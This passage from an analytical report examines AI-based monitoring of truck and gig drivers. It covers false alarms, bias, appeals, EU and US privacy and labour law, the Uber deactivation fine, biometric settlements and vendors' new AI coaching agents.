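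This adjustment can also hide danger, because if everyone on the night shift is exhausted, each driver may look average. The carrier should therefore use the unadjusted figures to judge its schedules and the adjusted ones to judge its drivers.

### Premiums, credit and postcodes

Supporters of usage-based insurance say it allows insurers to rely less on credit history and postcode, both of which can disadvantage poorer people and ethnic minorities. Jin and Vasserman found that driving scores help to predict claims even among otherwise similar drivers, which gives this argument some support.

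But an insurer can use driving data and still base prices on credit and postcode. The programs studied by Jin and Vasserman, and by Soleymanian and colleagues, gave a discount on a premium the insurer had already calculated. Suppose two equally careful drivers start with premiums of $1,000 and $1,600 because of their credit and postcodes. If each earns a 7% discount, they pay $930 and $1,488, and the gap between them shrinks only from $600 to $558. To close it, the insurer would have to give credit and postcode less weight in the original premium, and it has little commercial reason to do so if they still help to predict claims.

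Recorded braking and night driving can also act as proxies for postcode and income. An insurer or regulator could check for this by comparing the price per mile for groups with equal claims per mile. If one group pays more, it is paying for something other than its claims.

Grzelak and Brandao warn that insurers could use drowsiness data to attract only the customers who are cheapest to insure or to avoid paying claims. Biased software would make this worse, because if it mistook mild tiredness for drowsiness more often in one ethnic group, that group could pay more or lose cover.

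### Whom managers watch

Evidence that managers treat drivers unequally is limited. The most direct example is de Rochambeau's finding that Liberian managers tended to put trackers on the trucks of drivers from a different county. But those managers also had performance reasons for some of their choices, and the finding is about whom they tracked, not whom they punished.

When supervisors check some drivers more closely than others, drivers who behave the same way can appear to offend at different rates. If two drivers each use a phone ten times a month, and a supervisor watches 20% of one driver's clips and 60% of the other's, the supervisor will find about two offences by the first and six by the second. These figures then seem to justify watching the second driver more closely.

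Supervisors often have discretion in how they respond to clips. In the NIOSH study, some sites coached every driver with a serious clip and others only about half. Bias could influence who gets coached, though the variation alone doesn't show that it does. Researchers could test for bias by giving supervisors clips of the same offence with drivers of different apparent ethnicity, sex or age, and comparing the penalties they choose.

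Monitoring can also protect drivers from a biased manager. A system that records everyone by the same rule gives a distrusted driver some evidence of good work, as it seems to have done for honest minibus drivers in Nairobi. This protection works only if the manager reviews everyone's records in the same way.

### Disability and medical conditions

Drivers with medical conditions can face any of these problems. A drooping eyelid or partial facial paralysis may look like drowsiness to a camera, and some heart medicines slow the pulse that a wristband uses to estimate alertness. Grzelak and Brandao cite earlier research in which facial analysis worked less well on older adults with dementia. Few people with dementia drive for a living, but the finding shows that illness can affect facial analysis. Euro NCAP's list of drivers and conditions a system must handle omits eye disease and facial paralysis.

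Drivers can also miss an alarm when the detector is correct. A driver with hearing loss, for example, may not hear a spoken warning. Euro NCAP requires distraction warnings to combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, so a car that uses only a light and a chime can meet the requirement, although a vibrating seat would suit this driver better.

A scoring rule can be unfair to a disabled driver even if every measurement is right. A driver with diabetes who stops to check blood sugar will finish fewer deliveries an hour. If the carrier deducts pay for those minutes, the driver has a reason to skip a check that protects everyone on the road.

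Sometimes an alarm is correct and a medical condition, such as untreated sleep apnoea, is impairing the driver. The carrier then has good reason to stop the driver from working that day, but not necessarily to dismiss them. At Schneider, drivers whose apnoea was fully treated had serious preventable crashes at about the same rate as low-risk drivers. A rule excluding everyone with the diagnosis would have removed hundreds of drivers who were apparently no more dangerous than their colleagues.

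### Contesting an alert or a dismissal

A driver who contests a hard-braking event can point to the video clip, which may show a car cutting in. A drowsiness alert is harder to contest, because a driver with naturally narrow eyes may look sleepy to the reviewer too. The best evidence of an error would be that the system flags this driver far more often than equally alert drivers, but only the carrier or vendor has the records to show that.

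Gig workers have the same difficulty. De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* that they often lack official data to defend themselves when a client or platform uses performance data to accuse them wrongly. "Sousveillance" means that people under surveillance keep records of those in power. Some workers save dashboard footage, screenshots and chat logs in case they need to defend themselves. These records can help prove where a driver was or how a crash happened, but they can't show why a face check failed.

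Drivers whom the software misreads more often also spend more time on appeals, and they are unlikely to be paid for it. If contesting an alarm takes five minutes, Driver A in the example would need about four hours to contest the 50 false alarms that survive review, and Driver B would need more than eight.

Deleting reviewed clips that show no incident, as Leslie advises, protects drivers from later misuse of the footage, but it destroys evidence of false alarms that drivers could use in an appeal. A carrier could delete the video and keep a count of rejected alarms for each driver, which would show whether the system misreads some people more than others.

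An automated dismissal is harder to undo than an alert, because the driver may have no income during the appeal. A carrier's employee can speak to a supervisor, but a courier may have only the app that has locked him out. The EHRC's chairwoman, Kishwer Falkner, said that Manjang should not have needed a legal claim "to understand the opaque processes that affected his work". His case took about two and a half years to settle even with the support of a specialist law firm, a barrister, a union and a national regulator, and a courier without that help would probably have had to give up.

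## The case for strict limits, and whether limits hold

Drivers would have less need to contest a false alarm if their employer could not punish them for it. People who take a middle view of monitoring want limits like this, which would let carriers watch for fatigue and dangerous driving but restrict what a system records, who sees it and what they may do with it. The limits that hold best are built into the equipment or enforced by someone outside the company. A limit set only by a carrier's own policy is much weaker, because the carrier can rewrite the policy.

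### Monitoring on conditions

On the middle view, the danger that trucks and buses pose to other people justifies monitoring how someone drives, but not what the driver says to a spouse on the phone or how long lunch takes. A carrier that collects data to prevent crashes should therefore not sell it to insurers or use it to set delivery quotas or predict who will resign.

The warning should go to the driver first, because only the driver can react within seconds. If the driver looks at the road again, the employer usually has little need to know. Cameras should save a clip only when something triggers them, and the carrier should delete it soon afterwards so that nobody can leak or misuse it. Drivers should also have a say in the rules, because they bear the consequences of any mistakes.

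Supporters assume that these limits would reduce safety very little. They are probably right about a ban on continuous recording, because the cameras in both the NIOSH study and Hickman and Hanowski's trial saved clips only after a trigger. Early deletion has a clearer drawback, because it can destroy footage that would have cleared a driver. The effect of barring employers from disciplining drivers over alerts, or from seeing the alerts at all, is harder to predict.

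### Separating, pausing and auditing

Levy borrows the idea of a "governance seam" from the legal scholars Paul Ohm and Brett Frischmann as a way to separate the compulsory log from commercial monitoring. A seam is a deliberate break in a technology that makes data collected for one purpose harder to use for another. In a truck, this could mean a logging device with no connection to the carrier's speed, braking and video data. According to Levy, American regulators discussed a limit of this kind but did not adopt it.

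Separating mandated monitoring from commercial tracking would make the extra tracking more expensive, but a carrier could still buy a second device to do it. The separation would probably have the most effect on small carriers that got commercial tracking as part of a package, and little effect on large ones that wanted it long before the mandate.

Some vendors offer a more modest separation. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Teletrac Navman Adds Privacy Mode to Dual-Facing Dash Cams* describes a setting that pauses video of the driver while the camera still sounds alerts and records events such as phone use. A union could ask the company to keep the video off by default and turn it on only to investigate a persistent problem. But the software still has to analyse the driver to detect a phone, and the fleet manager controls the setting, so even drivers who distrust the manager have to take the manager's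 word that nobody can watch them. A shutter that drivers could close when parked would protect their privacy during rest more reliably.

Workers can also check the system themselves. De Los Santos and colleagues describe Para, a tool that Uber workers created to keep a second record of their hours. Other drivers track the gap between what platforms charge customers and what they pay drivers. The gig workers in the study valued such records but worried about the extra work, privacy and breaking the platforms' rules. Some had reason to worry about the rules, because contracts in this kind of work can forbid tools that block surveillance.

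### Australia's guidelines of 2024

Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) has turned many of these ideas into sample policies for carriers that use fatigue detectors. *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology (FDDT)* (2024) draws on 28 interviews with transport companies, vendors, police and others. The regulator wants companies to consult drivers before installing anything, and distinguishes this from merely telling them about a decision. It also wants companies to explain whether a supervisor can log in and watch a driver at any time.

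The sample policies allow only people in named positions to see the data and keep it out of performance reviews unless a driver has repeated fatigue or distraction events. They also give drivers "absolute authority to stop" without asking a supervisor. Participants in the regulator's 2019 interviews wanted the law to guarantee that right, but under these policies it is only a company promise.

NIOSH gives similar advice on introducing cameras. Jennifer Bell, who led its field study, recommended telling everyone affected in advance and using the equipment to reinforce existing safety policies instead of creating new ones (Olsavsky and Pratt, 2015, *NIOSH Co-hosts Motor Vehicle Safety Webinar*).

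The Australian templates leave the most important details to each company, including how long it keeps the data and what counts as "repeated" alerts. The exception for repeated alerts could cover most drivers. Companies told the regulator that distraction alerts are about four times as common as fatigue alerts, so a driver with one fatigue alert a month might also have four for distraction. If the company defined "repeated" as three alerts a month, it could use that driver's data in every review.

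The templates also reserve the company's right to change the policy at any time. A driver who tampers with the device can lose their job, but the templates set no penalty for a company that breaks its own privacy promises. The guidelines are voluntary, but carriers have a legal reason to adopt them, because the regulator expects companies that follow suitable parts of them to have an initial case that they took all reasonable steps. Consultation can still come too late, because some customers now require contractors to use fatigue detectors, which leaves drivers little to decide.

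### What a new European vehicle may store

The European Union has built some limits into the vehicle itself. Since 7 July 2026, every new passenger vehicle sold there has had to warn distracted drivers, according to the American magazine Reason. The warning comes after the driver has looked away for three to six seconds, depending on speed. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires drowsiness warnings too, and applies both requirements to cars, trucks and buses. It also requires an event data recorder, which stores information from just before, during and after a collision.

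| | Drowsiness and distraction warnings | Event data recorder | Camera added by a carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may keep | Only what it needs to work, with immediate deletion after processing | Speed, braking and similar data from around a collision, without identifying the vehicle or its owner | Whatever the carrier and vendor choose, within data protection law |
| Who may have the data | No third party at any time | National authorities, for accident research and analysis | Potentially supervisors, vendors, insurers and courts |

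The regulation does not define "third party", so a carrier that owns the truck might argue that the term does not cover it. Immediate deletion should make that argument pointless, because no data would be left to hand over. The technical rules also forbid the distraction system from identifying the driver.

Reason objects that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the storage rule. A driver cannot tell whether a car has deleted an image of his face. But manufacturers need approval before they can sell a vehicle, so authorities can inspect the design without waiting for a complaint. This makes the rule more likely to hold than a company policy, though no enforcement case has tested it yet.

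This limit's main weakness is that it covers only systems the manufacturer builds in, so a carrier can still install its own camera. The factory system also does not send its warnings to the dispatcher, who might otherwise end the trip.

American law is moving towards having cars intervene more strongly in driving. Reason reports that a 2021 act requires new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit driving. The federal vehicle-safety regulator missed its 2024 deadline for writing the rules and now aims to finish them by 2027.

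### Uber's automated suspensions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers cameras that European carriers add to trucks, as well as platforms' apps. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking this rule. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber could automatically suspend drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. The authority examined 2018 to 2022 and found that Uber had not properly informed drivers or given them adequate human review. The official notice, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites the GDPR's articles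 on automated decisions and on what companies must tell people when collecting their data.

The fine is the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber called it disproportionate and said its policies include human review. The drivers receive none of the money. The case was also slow. It began in 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. Six years later, Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against the company remain unresolved, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

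A right to human review is valuable because automated decisions are often wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. However, a company can technically comply with such a rule while doing very little review. An employee who handles 400 automated suspensions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve most of them.

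### The Platform Work Directive

The EU strengthened its rules for platforms in 2024 with the Platform Work Directive, which treats a platform that controls people's work as their employer unless the platform can show that they are self-employed. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and that only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

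All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Most European couriers therefore cannot yet rely on national laws implementing the directive. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive protecting whistle-blowers.

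It is too early for an enforced case under the directive, but courts have restrained platforms under older law. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The directive would make such a rule easier to find before it does harm, because workers' representatives could ask about it. The directive does not help a trucker employed by an ordinary carrier rather than a platform.

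### Tired drivers and angry drivers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers singled out workplaces and schools because of the imbalance of power there and because the technology is unreliable. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

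Fatigue is not an emotion under the act. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Commission's example of a system the ban does not cover, one that infers a professional driver's fatigue to alert the driver and suggest breaks. The guidelines are not binding, but the act's preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Cameras may therefore be used to infer tiredness from drooping eyelids, but generally not anger from a frown.

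The act has an exception for emotion recognition used for safety, but the Commission reads it narrowly. The exception covers the protection of life and health, but not general monitoring for stress and burnout or the protection of property, and the employer may not reuse the data for anything else. A fatigue detector needs no exception, so these conditions do not automatically apply to it. Drivers have to rely on the GDPR to stop a carrier from reusing the detector's data.

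The ban also does not cover software that uses no biometric data, such as a system that checks drivers' working hours for signs that they want to quit, as Omnitracs' software did. A system that checked their faces for the same signs might be illegal, though the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers intentions.

The closest enforcement case predates the ban. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse employees' and customers' emotions from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

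The act also affects drivers through its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

### Face scans in Illinois

American drivers have won money mainly under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to make certain disclosures and get permission before they collect scans of a person's face. According to *Samsara Dash Cam Lawsuit for Truck Drivers*, a page lawyers use to find clients, a violation can cost $1,000, or up to $5,000 in some cases.

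Drivers accused the camera vendor Lytx of scanning their face geometry without proper notice or consent. A federal judge approved a $4.25 million settlement in July 2025, according to Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025). CDLLife's *Judge approves $4.25 million payout in Lytx trucker face scan lawsuit* reports that 3,599 drivers joined, and FreightWaves' *Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case* puts their payments at about $650 to $850 each. A transport company in the same case had already paid $56,800 for 71 drivers, or $800 each, according to Mealey's *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (2025).

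Lytx denies that its system collects facial geometry or identifies drivers, and says it detects only behaviour. Because the case settled, no court decided whether this is true, or whether the law covers software that examines a face without identifying the person.

The claim against Samsara concerned identification more directly. According to the *Karling v. Samsara Inc. Settlement Agreement*, the suit began in December 2021 and focused on Camera ID, a feature that Samsara's customers can switch on. Samsara agreed to pay $3.95 million (Aljets, 2025, *Samsara $3.95M Dash Cam Biometric Privacy Settlement*).

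Unlike the GDPR fine, these settlements paid the drivers. They also gave other vendors a reason to follow the law. But a company can comply by getting drivers' signatures and then keep scanning their faces as before, so the law controls how companies introduce monitoring more than how much of it they do.

### Microphones, notices and union contracts

Other American rules vary by state. Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warns carriers to adapt their policies to different wiretap, biometric and notice laws. Federal wiretap law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for private conversations, so a driver's signed consent may not cover the other person on a phone call that the cab microphone picks up. Canada has enforced a limit on sound recording. After the privacy commissioner's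 investigation, Trimac made its microphones switch off when the driver sets the parking brake.

Notice laws impose less on employers. New York, for instance, requires written notice of some kinds of electronic monitoring but does not give workers a right to refuse it.

Attempts to go further have had mixed results. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. De Los Santos and colleagues report that Minnesota passed a law requiring large companies to disclose the quotas and speed measures they use to judge workers, soon after two Amazon workers organised a large study of the company's surveillance. That law concerns warehouse work, so it does little for delivery drivers.

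Union contracts can set much more specific limits. The Teamsters' contract with UPS, which runs until 2028, restricts video recording of drivers and limits the company's power to dismiss someone solely on tracking data. It makes an exception for dishonesty, so if a driver logs a lunch break while the van's location shows deliveries, the company can use the tracking data as evidence of a false record.

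These terms are easier to enforce than a company's own policy because a driver can file a grievance and the union can take it to an arbitrator. The Canadian forestry workers whose employer filmed their journeys to work won their case at arbitration in 2024. But few long-haul drivers have a union, and most Amazon van drivers work for small contractors.

### Consent when refusal costs the job

Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a Duane Morris podcast, advise employers to get written consent before collecting biometric data, ideally on an employee's first day. That protects the employer in court, but a new driver has usually given up another job by then and is unlikely to refuse.

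Suppose a driver who refuses a camera would lose four weeks of work at $1,000 a week. The driver will sign the consent form even if avoiding the camera is worth $3,900 to them. The signature shows only that the driver minds the camera less than losing $4,000. The motorists in Jin and Vasserman's study gave up only a discount by refusing, and at least 80% of them did not complete the program. Their choice is much better evidence of what people want than an employee's signature.

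A formal right to refuse does not solve this if refusing has other harmful consequences. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they took rides they considered unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The Hungarian authority took a similar view of employees in the bank case. It wanted their interests weighed separately against the bank's because of their subordinate position.

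Consent would mean more if drivers could refuse and keep the same job and pay, perhaps by choosing a camera that sounds alarms but sends nothing to the office. Where that is impractical, drivers can bargain as a group, since a carrier can replace one driver who refuses much more easily than all of them. Consultation is weaker because an employer can listen to objections and go ahead anyway.

### Whether a ban on discipline would cost safety

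Many drivers fear dismissal more than the camera, so a ban on using fatigue alerts for discipline would remove one of their main objections, but it could also reduce the safety benefit. In the Australian fleet that Fitzharris and colleagues studied, about 70% of the total fall in fatigue events came, at face value, from alarms that need not send anything to an employer. But notifying the company as well cut the remaining events by about five-sixths.

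A carrier can respond to an alert without punishing the driver. A dispatcher can cancel the rest of the trip or send another driver, and the Australian sample policies require drivers to obey an instruction to stop. The study doesn't show whether the extra reduction came from responses like these or from drivers being more careful because they feared the phone call. A ban on discipline would lose little of the reduction if it came from the responses, but more if it came from fear.

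Punishing drivers for drowsiness alarms can also reduce the number of alarms without making anyone more alert. A driver who expects a warning letter for every alarm has a reason to wear sunglasses that block the camera's infrared light. A better rule would forbid discipline for the alarm itself but allow it for ignoring an instruction to stop or for blocking the camera while driving. The carrier would also have to pay drivers for the time they stop to rest, because an unpaid stop works much like a fine for being tired.

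The case for a complete ban is weaker for phone use, because drivers can control it, unlike sleepiness. But Australian companies told the NHVR that they could resolve most phone incidents by talking to drivers, who were often unaware of the habit, and that very few needed discipline.

A randomised trial with three groups of drivers could settle much of this. One group would get alarms alone and another would get alarms plus a call to the dispatcher, with the carrier promising not to punish drivers in either. In the third group, the carrier could punish drivers. It should compare crashes and lane departures as well as eyelid closures, since drivers who fear punishment may learn to hide their eyes from the camera.

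## What the evidence implies for more capable AI monitoring

By late 2026, software could do much of the work that supervisors did in the coaching trials. It chooses which drivers need attention, prepares the coaching conversation and sometimes holds it. The findings about drivers give some idea of how well such software will work in trucks and other workplaces, but each prediction rests on an assumption that may be wrong.

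### What the new products do

An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one. In June 2026, Netradyne (2026) announced a Coaching Agent that picks drivers to coach based on goals their manager has set. It prepares each session with the driver's history, main alerts and a suggested plan. Another agent assembles the records after a collision. Netradyne describes the coaching as automatic, but managers presumably still lead many of the sessions.

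Samsara has automated some of the conversations as well. In February it launched an AI coach that speaks to drivers through the dash camera when it detects drowsiness or speeding, and listens for a reply (Samsara, 2026). An animated avatar delivers a weekly review, and a company can make it look like one of its managers. In March, Samsara added a 30-second briefing before each shift and scripts for coaching sessions run by managers (Finch, 2026, *Samsara Coach for Safety and New AI tools for high-impact manager coaching*). The software sends low-risk events to drivers to review alone and flags high-risk ones for managers (Transport Topics, *Samsara Expands AI Driver Coaching Features*). Geotab (2026) and Motive sell similar products, and Motive launched its version in Britain in June (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Motive AI Coach connected vehicle tech drives into UK*).

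Researchers at Virginia Tech have tested the alerts from some of these vendors' cameras, but not the coaching. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023), one driver texted, made calls, followed too closely and broke other rules on a test track. Motive's camera sounded an alert more often than Samsara's or Lytx's in most of the tests. But the researchers did not study false alerts in depth, so a camera that beeped far too often could still have scored well. They also did not measure whether the alerts made anyone safer.

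Motive paid for the study. It claimed that such benchmarks showed its camera was three to four times better than Samsara's, but an arbitrator later ruled those claims "literally false", according to a notice on Motive's *AI Dashcam* page. *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* (Fleet Maintenance, 2025) reports that in a 2024 Virginia Tech test, a camera from another vendor, Nauto, alerted the driver every time, after 3.8 seconds on average. Even a perfect result on a track would not show that an avatar can change how people drive.

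The evidence on drivers suggests five predictions about this kind of monitoring:

| Prediction | What has to be true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper review means employers monitor more behaviour | Cost is a main reason they don't already | Supported |
| Broader measurement shrinks displacement | The new measures cover what workers neglect, and workers have time for all of it | Untested (that it moves displacement elsewhere is plausible) |
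| Software coaches as well as a supervisor | Workers respond to the information, whoever delivers it | Untested |
| A small error rate produces many wrong decisions | Checks multiply faster than accuracy improves, and employers act on the results | Supported for errors, plausible for decisions |
| Data collected for one purpose finds others | Someone keeps the data and gains by reusing it | Supported |

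### Cheaper review

If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and a driver triggers five 30-second clips a week, watching the clips costs $1.25. Watching all 45 hours of the driver's week would cost $1,350, which few carriers would pay. If software could review the same 45 hours for 20 cents an hour, the bill would be $9.

Samsara already sells something between these extremes. In a traditional ride-along, a senior driver sits in the cab and takes notes. Samsara's version scores 10 to 30 minutes of continuous driving on 22 factors, according to Coker Jones in *Samsara introduces new AI capabilities*. A 30-minute session covers 12 times as much driving as the five clips in the example. The carrier can also run a session without telling the driver, which it can't do with a traditional ride-along.

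Insurers are extending checks on their own staff in the same way. PwC, which worked on the project, reports in *Beyond words* that AI let Avant, a doctors' insurer, reach 100% coverage in its quality checks for the first time. Aviva has automated quality checks in its wealth division, according to Insurance Times. Lorikeet (2026) sells a program that reviews every customer-support conversation, whether a person or an AI handled it.

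The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, meaning software that fully or partly automates a manager's tasks. Among firms that didn't use it, cost was the leading reason in every country. This is good evidence that lower prices will lead to more monitoring.

Cost is a limit, but so is staff resistance, which was the second most common reason in Japan and the four European countries. About 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the European countries and 40% in Japan, though the definition is broad enough to include scheduling software. European firms were less likely to track location or health than to track working time. In the United States, 55% of firms monitored workers' conversations, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025),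 which gives the unions' view of the same survey.

It is less clear that American unions limit monitoring. Equitable Growth (2026) reports that unionised workers were more likely than non-unionised workers to say their employer regularly used automated monitoring on them. They may simply know more about it, because some union contracts require employers to disclose it.

Cheaper review could also mean that fewer people see the footage. *Isaac aims to cut managers' workloads with AI* (Roberto, 2026) reports that Isaac, another vendor, designed its AI warnings to reduce the amount of video that managers review. A driver may well prefer having a program examine all the footage and store none of it over having a stranger watch a few clips.

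### Broader measurement

If a score covers more, a driver has fewer unscored tasks to neglect to save time. Samsara's ride-along is meant to assess judgement and anticipation, which cameras that look for single events often miss. The company also sells cameras that warn of obstacles behind a reversing vehicle. Both should help a driver who has time to do everything properly.

Otherwise, as in the earlier two-task example, the time may come from rest. This fits survey data from all 27 EU countries, in which Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, more stress and less ability to take breaks. The links were strongest where software directed tasks or set the pace, and outcomes tended to be worse where several practices were combined. But employers who already overwork people may also buy more of this software, so we cannot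 conclude from the survey that the software took away the breaks.

Responding to monitoring also takes time. Sum and colleagues cite research in which workers had to keep checking and responding to monitoring systems, which sometimes compromised safety.

Call centres have the same problem with speed and quality. Magzter's *Need to Make a Decision Ask the Machine* describes Conor Sprouls, who answers disability insurance calls at MetLife. While he helped a customer who had an anxiety disorder, software from Cogito prompted him on screen to show more empathy and, a few times, to respond faster. According to Best Practice AI, another employee said Cogito had helped her cut her average call time nearly in half.

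Shorter calls are an improvement only if they still solve the customer's problem. Suppose an agent takes 60 calls and cuts each from seven minutes to six, which saves an hour. If ten customers then have to ring back, their six-minute calls use up that hour, but the agent's average call time still looks better than before.

Cogito's *AI Makes Your Call Centers Brand Differentiators* claims that insurers such as MetLife improved first-call resolution by 5%, while call times fell by as much as 10%. If both happened in the same teams, the staff were not just hurrying people off the phone. But this is an advertisement, and it does not compare the results with those of similar teams that did not use the software.

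Office workers have also gamed monitoring. *Why do I feel somebody's watching me*, from the US Government Accountability Office, mentions workers who jiggled a mouse to meet arbitrary targets. A broader monitoring system might detect the jiggling, but it would still have trouble crediting an hour spent thinking or helping a colleague.

### Coaching by software

An AI coach falls between the supervisors' coaching that worked in the NIOSH study and the warning lights that had no clear effect alone. Unlike a light, it can explain a mistake, but it is not a person whose opinion the driver may care about.

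Software can teach some skills. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), personalised feedback from an AI coach improved people's performance on all six measures of empathy in conversation relative to a control group, and on four of the six relative to an instructional video. This is encouraging for call centres, where empathy is part of the job.

Results were more mixed in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which included a study of novice racing drivers. People who got explicit instructions from an AI coach followed the ideal line round the track better than people who only observed the coach. But across all the groups combined, the average distance from the ideal line did not improve.

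Neither result shows that software matches a human coach. The participants were also learning something difficult, whereas truckers already know how to put down their phones. If Andrew Miller is right that drivers change once they face some accountability, an avatar will work mainly when they believe a manager will see the record.

They may also resent it more. CX Foundation (2025), a customer-service website, cites research from Cornell suggesting that employees find AI monitoring more controlling than monitoring by people. Giving the avatar a manager's face might lend it some of the manager's authority, or might annoy drivers who realise the manager never watched the clip.

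Finch reports that Alasdair MacKechnie of the insurer Inigo told Samsara that coaching was clearly correlated with lower crash rates among its customers. However, carriers that coach their drivers may also be better run in other ways. The avatar had been on sale for only about a month, so the correlation must come almost entirely from older kinds of coaching.

Still, software does not have to match a supervisor to be useful. Suppose a supervisor's coaching reduces a driver's risky behaviour by 25%, but the supervisor has time to coach only 40% of drivers. If all drivers start out equally risky, the fleet's total risky behaviour falls by 10%. Software that reduces each driver's risky behaviour by only 12% but reaches everyone would do slightly better. Using both would probably be better than using either alone, but a carrier that dismissed its supervisors to pay for the software would gain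 very little.

A carrier could compare a supervisor, an AI coach and a combination of the two by randomly assigning drivers to each. Only a very large carrier, or several carriers together, could reliably measure the effect on crashes.

### Errors at scale

Netradyne advertises alerts with about 99% accuracy, and Geotab advertises "up to 99%". If the figure means that 99% of alerts are correct, a fleet of 1,000 drivers who each get 20 alerts a week would get about 200 false alerts a week, or more than 10,000 a year. If it means that the software classifies 99% of driving correctly, most drowsiness alerts would be false, as in the earlier examples.

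Software that checks everything can produce more mistakes than people who check a sample, even when the software is more accurate. Suppose an insurer's call agents take 2 million calls a year. If supervisors check 2% of the calls and misjudge 5% of those, they make 2,000 mistakes. Software that checks every call and misjudges 1% makes 20,000.

But full coverage can also treat each agent more fairly. In this example, an agent takes 4,000 calls a year and supervisors check 80 of them. If the agent handles 10% of calls badly, the share in the sample could easily fall anywhere from 4% to 16% by chance. Checking all 4,000 calls removes this sampling error, and occasional random misjudgements barely affect the agent's ranking.

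More data does not help when the software makes the same mistake about the same person every time. A researcher quoted in GAO's *Digital Surveillance* said that software for judging tone can wrongly penalise workers who have accents, or who don't sound cheerful on calls where cheerfulness would be inappropriate. A worker with an accent could lose marks on thousands of calls, and the number of calls would make the low score look more reliable.

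Whether an error leads to a wrong decision depends on how employers use the results. Representatives of eight of the 11 organisations GAO interviewed said that employers could misuse monitoring data by making employment decisions without human review. One researcher gave the example of a hotel housekeeper who cannot finish a room because there are no clean towels. A supervisor who was there would understand, but software might record only that the room was late.

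These interviews show that people who study the subject are worried, but they don't measure how often it happens. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used such tools reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% could not follow the software's reasoning. But 60% thought the tools had improved their decisions, though they were judging their own work. EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that most of these tools assist managers rather than replace them, but often make work more intense.

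### What better models could improve

A model that analyzes video of the road and the cab together might distinguish a driver who braked hard after texting from one who braked hard to avoid a child. Samsara's system for deciding which drivers to coach already accounts for weather and road conditions, according to Coker Jones.

AI can also check the alerts that other AI systems produce. The trade magazine Work Truck reported in April 2026 that the vendor LightMetrics had introduced a program that filters every alert before it reaches a manager. In the earlier example of two drivers, only 4% of Driver B's alarms were true. A filter that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones would raise that share to about 81%, much higher than human review did. But like human review, the filter would not silence alarms that sound in the cab before it checks them.

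Drivers who did nothing wrong could benefit most from more capable monitoring. Continuous analysis records hours of careful driving as well as the occasional hard brake. That record would help a good driver whose manager is suspicious, much as the trackers seem to have done in Nairobi. A complete file within minutes of a collision could clear a driver before the carrier suspends them. Nobody at the vendor needs to watch the driver's face if software can dismiss a false alarm.

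All of this is plausible, since image-recognition models have improved quickly. False alarms waste managers' time, so vendors will compete to reduce the total. But carriers have less reason to pay for better accuracy for the few drivers with the highest error rates, because they gain much less from it. Buyers could ask vendors to publish error rates for different groups of drivers, measured on randomly chosen hours of ordinary driving that people have labelled without seeing the software's output.

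### New uses for old data

Trimac used safety recordings for discipline, and GM allegedly sold driving data. AI agents make such reuse easier because they can assemble scattered records with very little effort. According to Netradyne's *Next-Generation Platform for Fleet Safety and Operations*, the company's agent prepares a collision file that includes the driver's history and can send it to claims staff, lawyers or an insurance adjuster. Alerts that a driver discussed with a coach months earlier could therefore end up in a dispute over who caused a crash.

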